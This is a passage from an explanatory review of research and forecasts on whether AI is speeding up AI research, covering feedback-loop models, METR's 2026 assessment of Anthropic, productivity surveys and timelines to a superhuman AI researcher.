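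Naam's argument is less useful as a forecast, because a loop that was five times too weak over the past year or so could strengthen quickly if AI took over a much larger share of research. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay, found the argument cogent but thought it rested on many assumptions. He also doubted the answer mattered much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman either way.

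The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has a different objection, about how AI companies work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But he expects friction to consume more of the benefit as companies add more AI workers, making progress closer to linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy" self-improvement and gives three causes.

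AI is best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error in predicting text, but leading researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He compares the excitement over automated AI research with earlier enthusiasm for AutoML, software that searched for better network designs. AutoML never changed his own work as a doctoral student.

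Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many AI workers in parallel. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher may use three or four agents well, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The last and smallest cause he gives is office politics, because people will still decide which projects receive billions of dollars' worth of compute.

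METR's research supports the point about diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. One explanation is that the agents could find the easy improvements but not the harder ones, which would require more capable agents rather than more of them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against gains from extra copies than against gains from better models.

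Later evidence weakens Lambert's other claim, that the intuition of the best few researchers will remain the bottleneck. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing small experiments more efficiently than the human experts in Sherburn's test. However, the model was given the research problems in that test, and Lambert's argument is mainly about deciding what to work on and combining many improvements in one model.

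Lambert also quotes a passage on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. According to the passage, the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has declined since, which is a sign that human creativity has diminishing returns.

Patents are a poor measure of this because they vary enormously in value and the rules for granting them have changed. The brake is real, but the feedback condition already includes it as a lower d. It rules out an explosion only if AI adds to research effort more slowly than the problems get harder. Allen's version also concerns the scientific understanding of intelligence, but developers have made AI far more capable without understanding in detail how it works.

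### The replies

Forethought's main reply to the complexity brake is in Eth and Davidson (2025). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses evidence from several areas of computing to compare how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew, and finds that software probably improved faster. In terms of the three factors, the return to research was probably above one, so ideas were getting harder to find, but not quickly enough to cancel the benefit of more researchers.

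Chan and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to ask what would happen after AI took over all the research. In that case, software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so b × c is one and only the return to research matters. The central estimates of that return they cite, from three areas of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9.

Their worked example uses the average of the three estimates. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, which corresponds to an E of 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings take:

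4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The estimates behind this calculation are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for the return extends below one, and a return below one would mean that progress slowed down even after full automation. The average estimate also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed of progress and the return stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years instead of 17 months. Compute also grew rapidly during the years covered by the data, so some of the gains credited to researchers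 may have come from the additional compute.

The assumption of full automation also explains much of the apparent conflict with Naam. Cunningham and colleagues put b × c at no more than about 0.56 for recent models, compared with 1 under full automation. Multiplying 0.56 by returns of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.7 to 1.1, so most of the range is still below the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues agree that AI had not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Naam and his critics can therefore both be right about the case each considers, and it is unclear how much of AI research will still need people in a few years.

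Chan and colleagues offer little data, but they cite a proof that growth can become explosive even if some tasks always remain unautomated, provided that AI takes over the others quickly enough. The proof assumes rapid automation of both software and hardware research. Nobody has measured which research tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

Adding researchers to AI companies could speed up progress much less than removing them would slow it. If researchers and compute are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), losing nine-tenths of the researchers cuts research effort by 82%, while having ten times as many with the same compute raises it only 1.8-fold. This weakens the argument that a much larger workforce ought to speed up progress because having a tenth of the present researchers would surely slow it a great deal.

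Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could deal with long training runs by continuing to improve an existing model or by making training efficient enough to shorten each run. Either would reduce the generation time by an unknown amount.

### Capability gains and efficiency gains

These calculations mostly treat AI progress as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre AI researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

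Tadepalli's model, published in October, distinguishes gains in capability from gains in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If a new AI system starts designing experiments that only people could design before, capability has risen. If it writes the same code with half the compute, efficiency has risen. Writing better code with the same compute also counts as a gain in efficiency, which differs from everyday usage.

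Gains in AI's efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for its own tasks, but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour stays the same. An explosion therefore requires that, each time cumulative research doubles, AI becomes at least twice as efficient and the limit that human-only tasks place on total research also at least doubles.

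Tadepalli estimates capability by converting METR's time horizons into a share of research work. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do 40% of the work, one doubling would leave them 16% and the next about 6%. Time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. These figures give capability a return of 3.45, far above the threshold of one.

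Efficiency barely passes, with a return of 1.07. Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of calculations |
|---|---|
| Both returns are above one, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability passes | 37% |
| Only efficiency passes | 7% |
| Neither passes | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and mostly describe the past. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the calculations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the calculations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

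The high return on capability is uncertain because it depends on assuming that the lengths of 96 METR tasks represent all of AI research, and that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's results contradict the second assumption, since models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. If the hardest research tasks are hard because they require judgement, a longer time horizon may leave more of them to people than these assumptions imply.

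The model also leaves out compute for experiments and for training, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion that the model allows. Two other assumptions make an explosion less likely in the model. AI never takes over the last human tasks, and superhuman skill at choosing research directions counts only as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli's condition describes where progress eventually leads if past trends continue, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now. A loop that is too weak today can therefore still meet Tadepalli's condition.

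## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself depends partly on how much AI already helps the people who build it. Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure that help in four ways.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | How much faster people finish the same kind of task with AI | Slow to run, and soon out of date |
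| Surveys | How much people think AI helps them | People misjudge their own speed |
| Code written by AI | The volume of work | More code is not the same as more research |
| Benchmark trends | How fast new models improve | The trend alone doesn't show the cause |

### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes the mistake partly to inexperience with AI. The models of that period had time horizons of about an hour, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of late-2026 models. The trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI helps them.

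METR could not repeat the randomised trial with newer models because, according to Kwa, developers had come to prefer working with AI too strongly. Those still willing to do half their tasks without AI would probably be those who gained least from it, so a trial of them would underestimate its effect.

METR's *Notes* describes a February 2026 analysis of 5,305 records of its technical staff using Claude Code. The analysis aimed to find an upper limit on how much AI raised their productivity. Such records can't easily provide more than an upper limit, because staff may use AI for work they would never have done themselves.

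### What technical workers report

In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people may spend the time they save on less important work.

Respondents to one question about value estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown in roughly the same period as the 2025 estimate, but the survey and the trial studied different people and tasks. METR's staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, which METR saw as a tentative reason to doubt the size of the reported gains.

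Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which reduces how much unimportant extra work could inflate the estimate. The company still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

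According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and thought its results provided little evidence about risk.

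The fourfold figure also fits poorly with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its overall progress. In Greenblatt's model, four times as much research labour with the same compute would make research about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). But in April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

### Code and experiments inside the companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The amount of code per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

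Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that nobody would have attempted before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

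OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used by AI coders. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The rise shows that OpenAI uses AI coders much more and expects them to be worth a lot of scarce compute, but it doesn't measure how much research they complete.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on parts of the research process. In one recurring test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

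Another project tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

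Evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a choice that turned out badly, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Including only bad human choices favours the models, so the improvement between models is more informative than the 64%.

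### From lines of code to research

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that code output rises by a factor M. In a standard economic model, total output then rises by:

U = M^β

If coding was half the job, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

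The estimated rise in total output depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move most of their time to other tasks. Producing eight times as much code in the little time left would require AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and total output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, researchers will code nearly all day, so AI would need to make coding only about four times as fast to produce the same amount of code, and total output would rise 3.1-fold.

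The quality of the code matters more:

| Assumption about the code | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 2.8-fold |
| AI speeds up important code less than routine code | 2.3- to 2.7-fold |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8- to 2.1-fold |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers wrote longer code when they could use AI. It is based on only ten developers, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa's central estimate was a 2.5-fold rise from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagreed. In Greenblatt's model, that rise would make research about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April.

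### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment*, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

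The data included unreleased models, which matter because a company can use a new model for research long before releasing it. METR dated these models by when most employees could first use them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try them itself. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, as someone looking only at public models could.

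METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times |

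Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation.

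METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The acceleration would also look larger than it was if Anthropic had an unusually slow period before October 2025. All these figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far they apply to more open-ended work.

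Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had seen this evidence, but readers have to trust its interpretation, and METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

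METR also disclosed two problems with the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave more detail in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, but added that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic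 risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on what AI's share was. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

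If AI causes a share s of the increase and the overall pace is r times the old one, AI alone raises the pace to:

1 + s × (r − 1)

With r at 1.9 and s at 0.8, the speed-up is about 1.7 times. With the lower estimate of r, 1.4, it is about 1.3 times. The choice of estimate matters because the lower result is close to what Greenblatt had expected for 2026, which was 1.15 to 1.3 times according to Mowshowitz.

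Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI has to speed up researchers by more than it speeds up overall progress. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both research labour and experiments, and if the two are equally important, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times.

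Informal polls on Slack gave a similar figure. In October, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement is only weak support for the figure. Cotra's result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Labour needs to be only about five times as productive if AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, algorithms supply half of that progress, and Greenblatt's exponents apply.

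In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead have come from reinforcement learning, which had given OpenAI the same benefit a year earlier. OpenAI's models, the blogger points out, began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original pace, but they aren't.

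This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It fits less well with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has recently fallen faster. Reinforcement learning can't explain that change, although larger training runs or better data might. METR already allows for non-AI causes at the start of the acceleration, but it bases its claim that AI accounts for most of the current increase on evidence that outsiders can't see.

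### Faster progress with growing inputs

Even if METR's 80% figure is right, its study doesn't show that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic was also adding staff and compute, which supported the old pace, and AI added to that pace. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI would have to make up for the missing growth in staff and compute as well as provide the extra speed.

Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues did, that research effort and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, and that doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. If AI doubles a company's research effort once and then improves no further, efficiency eventually ends up twice as high as it would have been. The company gains a total of ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years of progress, or about seven and a half months, and its pace then returns to normal.

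Anthropic has gained most of an extra year of progress since October 2025, so a single doubling of research effort would probably not be enough. Some of the additional effort came from better models, but some may have come from hiring, more compute for experiments, or a larger share of the chips for AI researchers. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the compute it uses for research. A company has a limited number of chips to move from other uses to AI research, so this shift cannot continue indefinitely.

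METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding.

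### What it does to older estimates

The study weakens estimates based on earlier AI models. Cunningham and colleagues used data up to April 2026 to estimate a 9% gain in research output per ECI point, compared with a threshold of 15%. Naam's more pessimistic estimate relied on their model. If AI's help has since grown faster than capability scores, both estimates understate how strong the feedback loop is now.

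The staff polls are a rough guide, but they rose threefold, from 4 times in March to 12 times in October. That increase would exceed the threshold of 15% per ECI point if Anthropic's models gained fewer than eight points in those seven months. At their earlier rate of roughly one point a month, they would have gained about seven, putting the loop just above the threshold. If progress had doubled and they had gained 14, the increase per point would be only about 8%. Faster progress is therefore not enough to show a stronger loop, and the polls are too unreliable to settle the question.

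*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines the three links in the loop. The link from more capable AI to more research labour now looks much stronger to Davidson. The link from labour to total research effort looks somewhat stronger, because progress doubled even though compute growth had not accelerated. This contradicts the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labour achieves almost nothing. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if the best new algorithms work only in larger training runs. The link from research effort to more capable AI looks only slightly stronger.

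Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that the study is only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even without one, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR published. In August, even its most optimistic forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect one to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

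They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
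| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal data, so a mistake in either would affect several of them. The earliest date moves back when Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's effect was only 1.2-fold in May. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

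Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In February 2026, before most of the evidence above was available, Kwa's simple model predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose work on data movement established the latency wall. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, because his forecast also includes a much slower path if no explosion happens.

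Researchers had disagreed along similar lines before the recent acceleration. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of the internal evidence but may also be more inclined to believe in their employers' plans. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recommended by other participants, so the results don't represent the field.

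Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep more of their best research models for internal use. METR's study has already shown how this makes progress harder for outsiders to follow.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

An AI company could run a better trial than METR can. Developers may refuse to work without AI, but they might accept last year's model for a few weeks. If the company randomly assigned older and newer models to research teams and compared how much useful research each team completed, it could directly estimate the benefit of each additional ECI point. Teams would need the same amount of compute, and someone who didn't know which model each team had used would have to judge the results.

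Companies could also publish the growth of their research staff, experimental compute and compute for running AI researchers alongside their estimates of algorithmic progress. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, algorithmic progress would keep speeding up even after the contributions of all three were subtracted. Anthropic has started to report how it divides its compute, but METR's most useful figures on algorithms remain secret.

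The next year of benchmark results should help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reinforcement learning gave each company a single boost, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising, and other companies that use AI heavily for research should speed up too. New tests will have to replace the saturated ones, and they should include open-ended research, because otherwise an acceleration confined to work with clear answers could look like a general one.

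Some evidence doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records can show whether AI is producing more new results, but not how much it helps with the expensive, unpublished work of training a leading model.
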